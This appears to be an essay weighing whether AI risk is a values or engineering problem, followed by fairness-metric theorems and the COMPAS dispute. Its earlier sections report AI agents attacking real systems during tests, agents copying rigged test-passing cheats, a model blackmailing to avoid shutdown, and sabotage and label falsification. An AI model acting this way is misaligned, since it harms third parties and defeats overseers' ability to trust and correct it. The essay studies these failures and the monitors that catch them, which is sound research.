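AISI's own mistakes contributed. Cyber Daily reports that AISI had misconfigured the tasks so that they had no apparent solution, which pushed the models towards more extreme solutions. AISI also hadn't told the models not to manipulate people, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction.

*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then recreated the test in simulation for AISI. Mythos 5 often attacked even in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Models from other companies showed similar but less pronounced results. Anthropic mentions a milder case, in which Claude Fable 5 justified fixing prices in a simulated business after calling the practice unethical.

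Of all the incidents, this is the strongest evidence for the technical camp. Mythos 5 could give the right answer when someone asked, but it attacked anyway. If it had been unable to recognise the harm, its makers might have needed to teach it better values. Engineers know how to make a model say what is right, and some kinds of training on values do change what it does, but they can't yet count on a model that says what is right to act accordingly.

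Newer Claude models take severely harmful actions less often. In Anthropic's simulated replication, Mythos 5 took one about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. How much of the improvement is real is unclear, because the newer models attacked only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, which was true in the replication. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change. Not all companies' models are improving. In September AISI found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models.

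### Cheating that spreads between agents

A flaw in one agent is more serious if other agents pick it up. Sumer Vaid, a researcher at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to test whether they do. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code would fail. The agent could honestly submit correct code anyway or report the fault, or it could cheat by writing code rigged to pass the test, which the instructions forbade.

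Working alone, 7% of agents running GPT-5.6 Luna, an OpenAI model, cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams and let them read a shared file of their teammates' work. Of those who saw a cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. In a later experiment with three OpenAI models, a single accepted cheat had most of the effect:

| Accepted cheats in view | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
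|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 9% | 17% |
| One | 96% | 86% | 58% |
| Three | 100% | 94% | 68% |

Luna's 44% cheating rate with nothing to copy probably comes from one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests is accepted. When Vaid gave lone agents that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, and with an empty file, only 4 of 68 cheated.

Catching cheats did not prevent further cheating. Vaid added an AI reviewer that rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who saw those cheats went on to cheat. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Warnings from honest agents worked better. Three rounds after the first cheat, 12% of agents in networks with warnings were cheating, compared with 30% in networks without them. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055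 agents followed the rule.

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and when it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This counts against the view that no company can make a model keep to a rule. But Vaid also cites an experiment by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier Claude model, Opus 4.7, copied teammates' cheats far more often than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Companies can evidently fix particular behaviours, but they can't yet predict in which settings a fix will hold.

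Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, and every task was a programming problem, so the experiments don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. Cheating can also start without being planted. Import AI (2026), a newsletter, describes a Google DeepMind study in which 100 agents worked on 71 open problems. One agent found a way to fool the grading system, and the trick spread through a shared library until other agents objected. But agents that copy a cheat may already have been looking for one. Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* suggests that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the message board used to organise the Hugging Face attack unless they were already looking for ways to cheat.

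### Would different values have prevented it?

Under the counterfactual test, it is hard to think of a theory of justice that would endorse what Mythos 5 did. A utilitarian would say the damage to strangers outweighed the benefit of solving a practice exercise. A libertarian would object to the trespass, and an egalitarian would see no benefit in it. Even someone who cared only about Anthropic's profits would have wanted the model to stop.

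However, people who cared more about caution might have prevented the incidents. Anthropic believes the incidents would not have occurred if the test environments had been cut off from the internet as intended. Engineers have known for decades how to isolate a computer, so the open connection counts as a human lapse rather than a technical hazard, and more checking would probably have caught it.

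The models' willingness to attack, by contrast, is a technical problem. Anthropic searched Mythos 5's training data for the source of its biased reasoning and found no single cause. Its checks before release had not shown how severe the problem was. More alignment training seems to reduce the bias, but the company learned that only afterwards, and the newer models still misbehave. No one had a fix at the time, so the failure did not come from a refusal to pay for one. Isolation is also of limited use outside a laboratory, since many customers want agents that can use the internet. Developers still make a value choice when they decide whether to release such an agent anyway.

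### The objection that AI is a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think this is the wrong way to look at the danger. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades as organisations learned to use them. On their view, the danger depends mostly on where people deploy a system and what they let it control. They doubt that a system could cause a catastrophe by misreading its orders, because nobody would give it enough power to do so until it had proved reliable in less important jobs. They regard catastrophic misalignment as speculative, and would rather make institutions resilient to many kinds of failure than build policy around this one.

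Some security specialists read the incidents in the same way. In *When AI doesn't know the target is real*, McKerchar argues that OpenAI's break-in was mainly about containment, that long-established security practices still determine the outcome, and that Anthropic's first disclosure shows the same thing. McKerchar wrote this in the summer, when Anthropic also described its incidents as mainly operational. Anthropic changed its view after studying them.

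In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, a magazine essay from October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has set the terms of the debate by presenting its products as the work of special geniuses, and therefore as uniquely dangerous. He says journalists then assume that the people who build the technology know best. Ball is right that building a system doesn't make somebody good at forecasting its effects. But the industry's account could be self-serving and still be true, and some of the best evidence now comes from outside the industry. AISI is part of the British government, and METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face attack without payment from OpenAI, although it accepted free credits for using the company's models.

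Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is stronger, and the incidents partly support it, because the damage was limited and some of the remedies are ordinary. Anthropic found that its new monitors, which can block an action as it happens, reliably catch this behaviour. It also found that the safeguards on one of its public models would have stopped the three main incidents. In Vaid's experiments, an employer could have prevented much of the cheating by deleting one sentence from the instructions.

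The incidents count against their claim that systems will have to prove themselves first. Mythos 5 was tested before release, but the tests missed the problem because none of them combined mixed signals about whether the target was real with a task that had no permitted solution. Anthropic describes building tests that show how a model will behave in actual use as an open research problem. A monitor that reads a model's reasoning afterwards would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning persuaded it that the target was simulated. A record of good behaviour in small jobs is only reassuring if the system will behave the same way in large ones, and Carlsmith says engineers can't safely check that.

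### From reckless agents to extinction

None of this comes close to showing that AI will kill everyone. For that to happen, systems would have to become far more capable, their behaviour would have to threaten human survival, and everyone who tried to stop them would have to fail. The incidents are relevant mainly to the second condition, and only partly. Anthropic found no sign that the Claude models were pursuing any goal beyond solving the exercise, and no attempt to hide what they had done. In some cases the models tried to stop. OpenAI's agents did work together, but they did so to score well on a test.

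Carlsmith warns against reading too much into flaws like these. Faulty training might produce an AI that sometimes lies, cheats or looks for access it shouldn't have, but still might not try to take over the world at the first opportunity. In a more powerful system, recklessness alone could be dangerous. Amodei's swarm could disable the internet without any grand ambition. But the damage Amodei describes is financial, and losing hundreds of billions of dollars is far less severe than the death of every human being.

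The best-known estimates of extinction risk don't come from the incidents either. Ball reports that Evan Hubinger, a researcher at Anthropic, put the chance of AI wiping out humanity within a decade at more than 10%, and that Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, called this "not unreasonable". These are personal judgements that nobody could calculate from a handful of break-ins. Yudkowsky and Soares published their much bleaker forecast before any of the incidents. The forecast depends on their account of how training works, and on whether a superintelligence would leave people any chance to correct it.

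Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in existing models was low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They gave much less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and relied on the company's internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing.

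If the risk is low because the models' abilities are limited, it may not stay low as those abilities grow. Anthropic acknowledges in its report that dangerous abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models grow, and that models might recognise tests more often than the company believes. The limits may already be loosening. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low. But METR thinks those models may already have crossed the threshold that Anthropic set as an early warning that AI was taking over the work of building better AI.

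## The case that values and engineering cannot be separated

Both of the previous arguments and the counterfactual test assume that either values or engineering can change while the other stays fixed. A third group of writers thinks this is often impossible. In their view, the available engineering limits which values a system can have, and the values people choose determine what engineers have to build.

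Gabriel calls the opposing view the "simple thesis". It holds that engineers can solve the technical problem first and load in whatever values people like afterwards. If this is right, philosophical work on which values to choose can wait until the technical problem is solved.

### Why some moral views are harder to build

Gabriel doubted the simple thesis because reinforcement learning trains systems by trial and error to collect as much total reward as they can. Act utilitarianism, which holds that the right action is the one that creates the most happiness overall, has the same structure. Theories of rights don't, because a right protects a person even when violating it would do more good in total.

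Suppose the office wants its agent never to stop a household's payments without a hearing. It awards 1 point for each closed case and deducts 500 for each skipped hearing. If one long hearing would hold up 600 other cases, the agent scores 100 points more by skipping it. With a larger penalty, the agent would still skip a hearing if enough cases were waiting. An infinite penalty would make the agent avoid any action with the slightest chance of leading to a skipped hearing, so it might never close a case.

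Reward training also fits badly with the view that justice only requires everyone to have enough, since a system that maximises keeps seeking more after everyone has enough. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposed a partial remedy, the "quantilizer", which makes an agent indifferent between all outcomes in a top tier.

Gabriel put the argument cautiously, and some of it has dated. Kantian ethics requires a grasp of what a reason is, which most AI systems lacked in 2020, but a chatbot can now discuss reasons at length. Engineers can also protect some rights without changing the reward. The office's payment software could reject any stop order that lacks a hearing number. That works because a computer can easily check whether a hearing took place, but a claimant's right to respectful treatment would be much harder to protect this way. So the limits make some moral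 views harder to build, but not impossible, and they shift as engineering improves.

They also complicate the earlier arithmetic, which used the same chance of success, *p*, for a good aim worth 100 and a mediocre aim worth 60. If engineers can instil the mediocre aim with a probability of 0.9, its expected value is 54. The good aim is the better choice only if they can instil it with a probability above 0.54. People choosing between the aims would therefore need the engineers' estimates of both probabilities.

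The engineering also depends on which values are chosen. Suppose the minister tells the agent to clear the backlog. An agent that follows instructions literally might close every file unread, much as an AI system trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game drove in circles and never finished the race. To do what the minister meant, the agent needs a good grasp of language and of how offices work. To serve the claimants' interests, it needs to know what is good for them, which they may not know themselves, and it may have to refuse the minister's order. Gabriel treats these as different goals for alignment, and each would require different engineering work.

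Engineering for one value can also damage another. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* cites a finding that methods for reducing toxic language can bias a model's predictions against marginalised groups. It also cites a mathematical proof that learning is harder when a system must be both robust and private than when it must be only one of them. Someone who wants both has to decide how much of each to give up, and could not have known that before the proof.

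### Value questions that appear during building

*Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz, 2021) argues that better learning methods can't supply all the values a system needs. It distinguishes *normative uncertainty*, where more data can help the system learn a standard that already exists, from *normative indeterminacy*, where more data doesn't help because people have no standard or consensus for the system to learn.

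For example, suppose a welfare office pays benefits to households, and a claimant's adult son sleeps at her flat a few nights a week. The law doesn't say how many nights make him a member of the household, and for years officials have used their judgement. A programmer who automates the decision needs a specific number. The problem resembles the ancient puzzle of which grain of sand, when removed, makes a heap stop being a heap.

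Dobbe and colleagues describe three common responses to such vagueness:

- Some people assume that a correct boundary exists and that nobody knows it yet. They try to infer it from how people behave, as in Russell's proposal for machines that learn human preferences.
- Others think that no description could capture everything people value. They tend to reject some systems outright, as critics do when they compare face recognition to plutonium.
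- Still others think a word means whatever a community agrees it means. They tend to look for measures of bias that the community can accept.

This scheme is a bit too neat, since a person can oppose face recognition because they fear the police, without any theory about vagueness. But it is useful for the welfare office, because each response leaves something out. A system that learned from how officials have treated adult sons would learn the officials' habits, including any unfair ones. Refusing to automate leaves the officials' inconsistent judgements in place. A bias measure could show that the cutoff hurts some ethnic groups more than others, but not how many nights the cutoff should be.

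Dobbe and colleagues therefore want developers to work in a loop. Developers first decide whom the system is for and how people will judge it, then what information it will use, what it will optimise and who will oversee it. A hard choice at any stage can send them back to the beginning. Dobbe and colleagues borrow the idea of parity from Chang, who developed it for one person's choices, and apply it to groups with unequal power, which makes the choices political. So they want the people affected to be able to object, and developers to treat objections as information about flaws in the design.

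The example of the adult son gives good reason to doubt that a parliament could ever hand engineers a complete list of values. But it doesn't show that the value question and the technical question are the same. People could argue for a year about what the number of nights should be, even though storing it takes one line of code.

### Misalignment as a problem of delegation

In *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, Travis LaCroix of Durham University treats AI misalignment as a special case of the coordination problems that can arise when one person, the principal, delegates a task to another, the agent. Economists have long studied these problems. A company's manager, for example, may want something different from what its shareholders want, or may know things the shareholders can't check. LaCroix looks for the sources of misalignment in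 the system's objective, in the information people have about the system, and in whose interests count.

Predictive policing involves all three. A police force wants to reduce crime, but nobody can observe all crime, so the software learns from arrests. Arrests partly reflect where officers have patrolled. The software sends more officers to heavily patrolled districts, where they make more arrests, and the districts then look more dangerous. The residents bear most of the harm and have the least power to correct it. They need both better data and a say in how the software is used, because neither alone would bring about the other.

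LaCroix concludes that alignment is fundamentally a problem of governance rather than engineering alone. One difficulty is that training can leave an AI system with an aim that nobody programmed, as when the welfare office's agent learned to agree with the fraud officer's note. LaCroix, however, thinks a system has no values of its own, only the objective that people program into it. Another difficulty is that a regulator can't enforce a rule if nobody can tell whether the system is following it, and LaCroix accepts that some complex systems may be impossible to verify.

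LaCroix also predicts that alignment gets harder as systems become more general, spread to more uses and affect a more varied public. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, was comparatively easy to align because it had one narrow task and few people had conflicting interests in it. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to inspect and serves people who want different things from it. If LaCroix is right, the technical difficulty and the disagreement about values will probably grow together.

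### Can teaching ethics make a model safer?

If values and engineering are entangled, the moral content of training should affect how reliably a model behaves. Anthropic's *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence of this. Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional scenario to avoid being shut down. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training, then tested whether it would commit blackmail, sabotage a competitor's research or frame someone for a crime. They measured the training material in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

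| Extra training | Amount of text | Average rate of misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar examples in which the AI also reasons about ethics | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More examples with ethical reasoning | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

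The advice result is the most surprising, because in those examples the user had the dilemma and Claude only talked, whereas in the tests Claude had to act by itself. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit a passage of Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes itself as a detailed account of the company's intentions for Claude's values and behaviour. When the researchers left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%.

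In another experiment, Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about the constitution and on fictional stories about AIs that behave well. Its blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail. In related runs, the benefits of the constitution documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. By contrast, training on close copies of the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits.

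These results count against the simple thesis, because written explanations of values were part of the engineering. But they are weaker evidence for inseparability than they seem, because the AI refuses to do wrong in both the 15% row and the 3% row. The researchers changed the method and kept the verdict the same. A better test would teach models rival moral views and compare how well each view held. Kutasov and colleagues ran a slightly similar test, generating examples with instructions that stressed honesty, deference to humans or respect for rules, and found that a mixture worked best. All of those values rule out blackmail, though, so the experiment doesn't show whether rights are harder to teach than utilitarianism.

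It is also unclear how far the improvement extends. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written in December for the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models, Lindsey (2026) judged that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results from Kutasov and colleagues, who were reporting the methods that had worked best on their tests. They also warned that the methods wouldn't stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating. Anthropic had used the methods on every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but later Claude models still broke into real organisations' systems.

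OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less success in early experiments in which researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AI. The effects tended to disappear after the model learned to reason, and they didn't carry over to realistic conversations and tasks. The two companies used different models and documents, so neither result refutes the other, but Anthropic's method may not work everywhere.

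A model may also learn to describe its values without adopting them. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers to "what does Claude think" and "what do you think". Lindsey adds that newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, so researchers who read only a model's words may miss what it is doing.

Deciding whether a behaviour counts as a failure can require a value choice. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes et al., 2026) describes four further alignment failures in models from several companies: sabotaging code, assisting fraud, falsifying labels and coaching whistleblowers. Almost everyone would agree that the first three are failures. But informed people disagree about whether an AI should ever help a whistleblower, and engineers can't measure progress on that behaviour until someone decides whether it is a failure.

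### One problem or two?

The evidence is much stronger that values and engineering affect each other than that they are a single problem. Even LaCroix claims only that the sources of misalignment affect one another in practice, and accepts that analysts can tell them apart. Each problem can also occur without the other. The welfare office's wage bug was a bug under everyone's values, and the quarrel over grocery money would continue even if the software were perfect.

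The interaction between values and engineering still affects whether we can say which risks are the main ones. The earlier arithmetic multiplied the chance of instilling an aim by the worth of that aim. When two quantities are multiplied, neither contributes a definite share of the result, just as no definite share of a rectangle's area comes from its width. So wherever values and engineering interact, it makes no sense to claim that some percentage of AI risk is "really" about values.

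It still makes sense to ask which side of the rectangle to lengthen, and the counterfactual test is a question of that kind. But the test must also allow for the possibility that neither change would have been enough alone. In predictive policing, for instance, the patrols might not change unless residents had both better data and more power.

### How separate are the research fields?

If the problems interact, the people who study them should presumably talk to each other. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025) examined 6,442 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. Among authors with more than one paper, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics.

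Some of Roytburg and Miller's other numbers are less striking than they first appear. They state in their abstract that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields. In the detailed results, though, the 5% are authors rather than papers, and the best-connected 5% lie on 88.1% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher. When Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels "safety" and "ethics" at random, the figure was still 86.4%. So it is high mostly because a few people collaborate very widely, which would be true without any divide.

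They also found that 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% under random labels. The gap is real, but only 15.0% of pairs of ethics researchers were that close, so the ethics camp is not very closely connected itself. The labels are also rough because they come from keywords. "Explainability" counts towards safety and "transparency" towards ethics, and about half of the authors in the network had matched keywords from both lists.

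The other large study, by Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh, covered 3,555 papers on AI ethics or AI safety. They had an AI model score each paper from 1 to 4 on how seriously it engaged with the other field, and on how far it combined the two fields' ideas. Papers that scored below 3 on both, 95.4% of the total, counted as "disengagement". Three quarters of the ethics papers and 60% of the safety papers never mentioned the other field. Only 59 papers engaged closely and combined ideas from both.

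Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define disengagement as a deliberate refusal to engage, but their scores can't distinguish refusal from having no reason to raise the subject. A paper about making image recognition more reliable, for example, may not need to discuss justice. The scores are also uncertain. When the researchers checked 272 papers by hand, they agreed only modestly with the model's scores until they read its reasons and revised some of their own. Open hostility was rare, at about 1.5% of ethics papers and 0.3% of safety papers.

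Neither study can show whether the problems themselves are separate, because researchers might stay apart out of habit or because different people fund them. But the lack of contact between the fields probably does harm. None of the 59 papers that bridged the fields dealt with making models robust against attack, compared with about a fifth of the disengaged papers, so if a security measure makes a model less fair, few people may be in a position to notice.

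### Does talk of catastrophe distract from present harm?

Many people on the ethics side share Domino and Weedon's complaint that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from present harm. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial urging readers to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the complaint in three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom. One group read five news headlines, with short opening texts, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were, or how large their impact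 would be. The researchers had registered their hypotheses in advance.

The catastrophe headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They didn't consistently lower concern about immediate harms, and in the first experiment they raised it slightly. In the second experiment, people who had read about catastrophe rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, but that result narrowly missed statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests, and it didn't reappear in the third, larger experiment. Participants thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones, whatever they had read.

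Campaigners have found a similar pattern. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern about AI rises when the message is about harms people could face in their own lives, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health.

*Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, a post on the forum LessWrong, concludes from the experiments that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of present problems.

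The careful wording is better. Participants read a few headlines once and answered straight away, so the experiments can't rule out an effect from years of such coverage. Hoes and Gilardi also asked some participants about signing a petition and supporting AI policies, but their main text doesn't report the answers. More importantly, the experiments measured worry, and people can worry about two things at once, whereas research budgets and parliamentary timetables are fixed, at least in the short run. When the United Kingdom put £100 million into its taskforce on the newest models, that money might otherwise have gone to work on biased welfare software, or to something other than AI. Finding out would require records of what officials and funders had otherwise planned, which a survey of the public can't supply.

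AI safety and work on bias don't always compete for money. Roytburg and Miller point out that tools that safety researchers developed for looking inside a model could also help auditors find bias. A grant for such tools might serve both camps. The two can still compete for time, since a committee that has one afternoon for AI and spends it on extinction can't also discuss how a welfare office uses AI.

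## Whether engineering can settle what is fair

Fairness in prediction is a good test of whether measurement can settle moral questions about AI. When a model predicts who will commit a crime or repay a loan, people can count its mistakes and compare the counts for men and women, or for black and white people. Researchers have turned many such comparisons into definitions of fairness, and have proved that several of the most popular definitions conflict.

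### What the measures count

A yes-or-no prediction can turn out in four ways. At a cutoff of 80, the imaginary welfare office's repaired model produces these numbers:

| | Model flags the household | Model doesn't flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Household broke the rules | 800 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Household kept the rules | 1,700 | 97,300 | 99,000 |
| Total | 2,500 | 97,500 | 100,000 |

The rows give a false positive rate of 1.7% (1,700 of 99,000) and a false negative rate of 20% (200 of 1,000). An official looking at a flagged file instead needs to know how often flags are correct. Of the 2,500 flagged households, 800 broke the rules, so 32% of flags are correct. Statisticians call this share the *positive predictive value*, or PPV.

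Suppose the office wants to treat two ethnic groups fairly. With equal false positive rates, an innocent household runs the same risk of losing its rent money in either group. With equal false negative rates, rule-breakers escape equally often in both groups. With equal PPVs, a flag is equally good evidence against a household from either group.

*Calibration* applies the idea of equal evidence to the risk scores by requiring a given score to correspond to the same actual likelihood in every group. Of the households the model gives a 30% risk, about 30% in each group should turn out to have broken the rules. A fair office would probably want all of this.

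### Why a model usually can't satisfy them all

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that one equation connects the PPV, the two error rates and the base rate, which is the share of a group that actually has the trait. Deriving it takes three steps, starting with a group of *N* people whose base rate is *p*.

1. In this group, *pN* people have the trait. The model misses some of them and correctly flags the rest, which is *pN* × (1 − FNR) people, where FNR is the false negative rate.
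2. For each correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. If 80% of flags are correct, for example, there is one wrong flag for every four correct ones. So the model wrongly flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV people.
3. The false positive rate (FPR) is that number divided by the (1 − *p*)*N* people who don't have the trait. *N* cancels out:

**FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)**

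If two groups have the same PPV and false negative rate, the last two terms are the same for both. The first term differs whenever the base rates differ, so the false positive rates must differ too.

Suppose a model is used to flag people with a certain trait in two groups of 1,000. In the first group, 50% of people have the trait, and in the second, 20% do. In both groups, 80% of the flags are correct and the model misses 20% of the people with the trait.

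| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the trait | 500 | 200 |
| Correct flags | 400 | 160 |
| Wrong flags | 100 | 40 |
| People without the trait | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

An innocent person in group A is four times as likely to be flagged as an innocent person in group B, even though the flags are equally reliable and the model catches the same share of offenders in each group. An engineer could cut group A's false positive rate to 5% and keep 80% of its flags correct, but the model would then miss 400 of the group's 500 offenders. Or the engineer could raise group B's false positive rate to 20% by wrongly flagging another 120 people. That would equalise both error rates without making anyone better off, and only half of group B's flags would be correct.

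The conflict disappears if the base rates are equal or if the model predicts perfectly and so flags nobody wrongly. For yes-or-no predictions, it is enough that the model never flags an innocent person, because its false positive rate is then zero in every group, even if it misses some offenders.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores. They considered three conditions. Scores should be calibrated in each group, people who have the trait should get the same average score in both groups, and so should people who don't. No method can meet all three conditions unless the base rates are equal or the predictions are perfect.

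Let *p* be a group's base rate, the share of its people who have the trait. Let *y* be the average score of people with the trait and *x* the average score of people without it. If the scores are calibrated, they add up to the number of people in the group who have the trait, so *py* + (1 − *p*)*x* = *p*. Rearranging gives *x* = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). With a base rate of 50%, *x* must equal 1 − *y*. With a base rate of 20%, it must equal a quarter of 1 − *y*. The same *x* and *y* can satisfy both equations only if *y* is 1 and *x* is 0, so the model must give every person with the trait a score of 1 and everyone else a score of 0.

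Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that even approximately meeting the three conditions requires nearly equal base rates across the groups or nearly perfect predictions. Their proof doesn't depend on how the scores are produced, so it applies equally to scores from a statistical model, a fraud officer's intuition, or a chatbot asked to rate applications.

### The COMPAS dispute

Chouldechova, like Kleinberg and colleagues, was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that the company Northpointe sold to American courts. COMPAS scores defendants from 1 to 10 on how likely they are to reoffend, using a questionnaire that asks about things like past arrests, work and housing, but not race. Judges see the score when deciding whether to release someone before trial.

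In May 2016, the investigative newsroom ProPublica reported that COMPAS was biased against black defendants. Its reporters had compared the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with police records for the following two years. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, explained the method. These are the main figures, with the base rates that Chouldechova calculated from the same data:

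| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of reoffending | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| PPV | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica emphasised that, among people who didn't reoffend, black defendants were almost twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk label. Northpointe replied that the label was about equally reliable for both races, and other researchers found that the scores were calibrated. Both sides' figures were correct. Putting the base rates, PPVs and false negative rates into Chouldechova's equation gives false positive rates of 44% for black defendants and 23% for white defendants, almost exactly what ProPublica found.

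Chouldechova found a large imbalance even at a higher cutoff for "high risk" than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low. Criminal history didn't explain all of it. Among people who didn't reoffend, the odds of a high-risk label were 2.6 times higher for black defendants, and still 1.7 times higher after she adjusted for age, sex, previous offences and the seriousness of the charge.

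*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found that a mistake in building the data set had inflated the overall two-year reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The base rates in the table are therefore probably too high, although the mistake had little effect on the error rates.

Police records show who was arrested, which leaves out the many offenders who are never caught. Chouldechova cites FBI figures showing that police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police are more likely to catch black offenders than white ones, some of the difference in base rates reflects policing, and some of the "correct" flags only predict whom the police will arrest. An engineer can't fix that by choosing a different fairness measure, because all of the measures rely on the same records.

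### What the theorems leave open

The theorems show that someone has to choose between measures, but engineers can sometimes make that choice matter much less. Suppose better data raised the PPV in the two invented groups from 80% to 95%, and the model still missed 20% of offenders in each. The false positive rates would fall from 20% and 5% to about 4% and 1%. Group A's rate would still be four times as high, but the difference between the groups would shrink from 15 percentage points to about three.

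The theorems also don't show that all of the measures deserve to count as fairness. The philosopher Brian Hedden argues in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* that most of them don't. He imagines giving each person a coin at random and then sending each person at random to one of two rooms. Every coin has a label with its true chance of landing heads. An algorithm reads the label and predicts heads if the chance is above half. It ignores the room, and no other method could be expected to predict better. Suppose the coins then land exactly as often as their labels suggest:

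| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 with a 75% chance of heads, 8 with a 12.5% chance | 10 with a 60% chance, 10 with a 40% chance |
| Base rate of heads | 10 of 20 | 10 of 20 |
| False positive rate | 30% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
| PPV | 75% | 60% |

The algorithm makes more mistakes in room B because the coins there are harder to predict. Nobody has treated the people in room B unfairly, yet the algorithm fails ten of the eleven fairness measures that Hedden considers, all except calibration, even though the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that none of those ten can be a requirement of fairness.

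Hedden's example shows that unequal error rates don't prove unfairness. But Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply that morally different kinds of prediction need different fairness constraints. One difference is that a coin's label contains everything relevant about it without anybody having to decide what to write there, whereas somebody chooses which facts about a defendant to record and use. If a court keeps thin records on one group, those people are harder to predict, and their higher error rate is a sign of neglect.

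Hedden accepts that room membership, unlike race, has no history of oppression behind it, and that unequal error rates can be evidence of unfairness. Treating them as evidence seems right. An auditor who finds a large gap in error rates has a reason to look for the cause, but may find nothing to correct.

### How error rates can mislead

Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel of Stanford University argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2018) that engineers who equalise error rates can hurt the people they want to protect.

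They start with a rule for deciding whom to detain before trial. If a defendant has probability *r* of committing a violent crime, and preventing that crime is worth *b*, detention has an expected benefit of *rb*. If detention costs *c*, a court should detain the defendant when *rb* is at least *c*, or equivalently when *r* is at least *c*/*b*. A society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime would set the cutoff at 25% for everyone.

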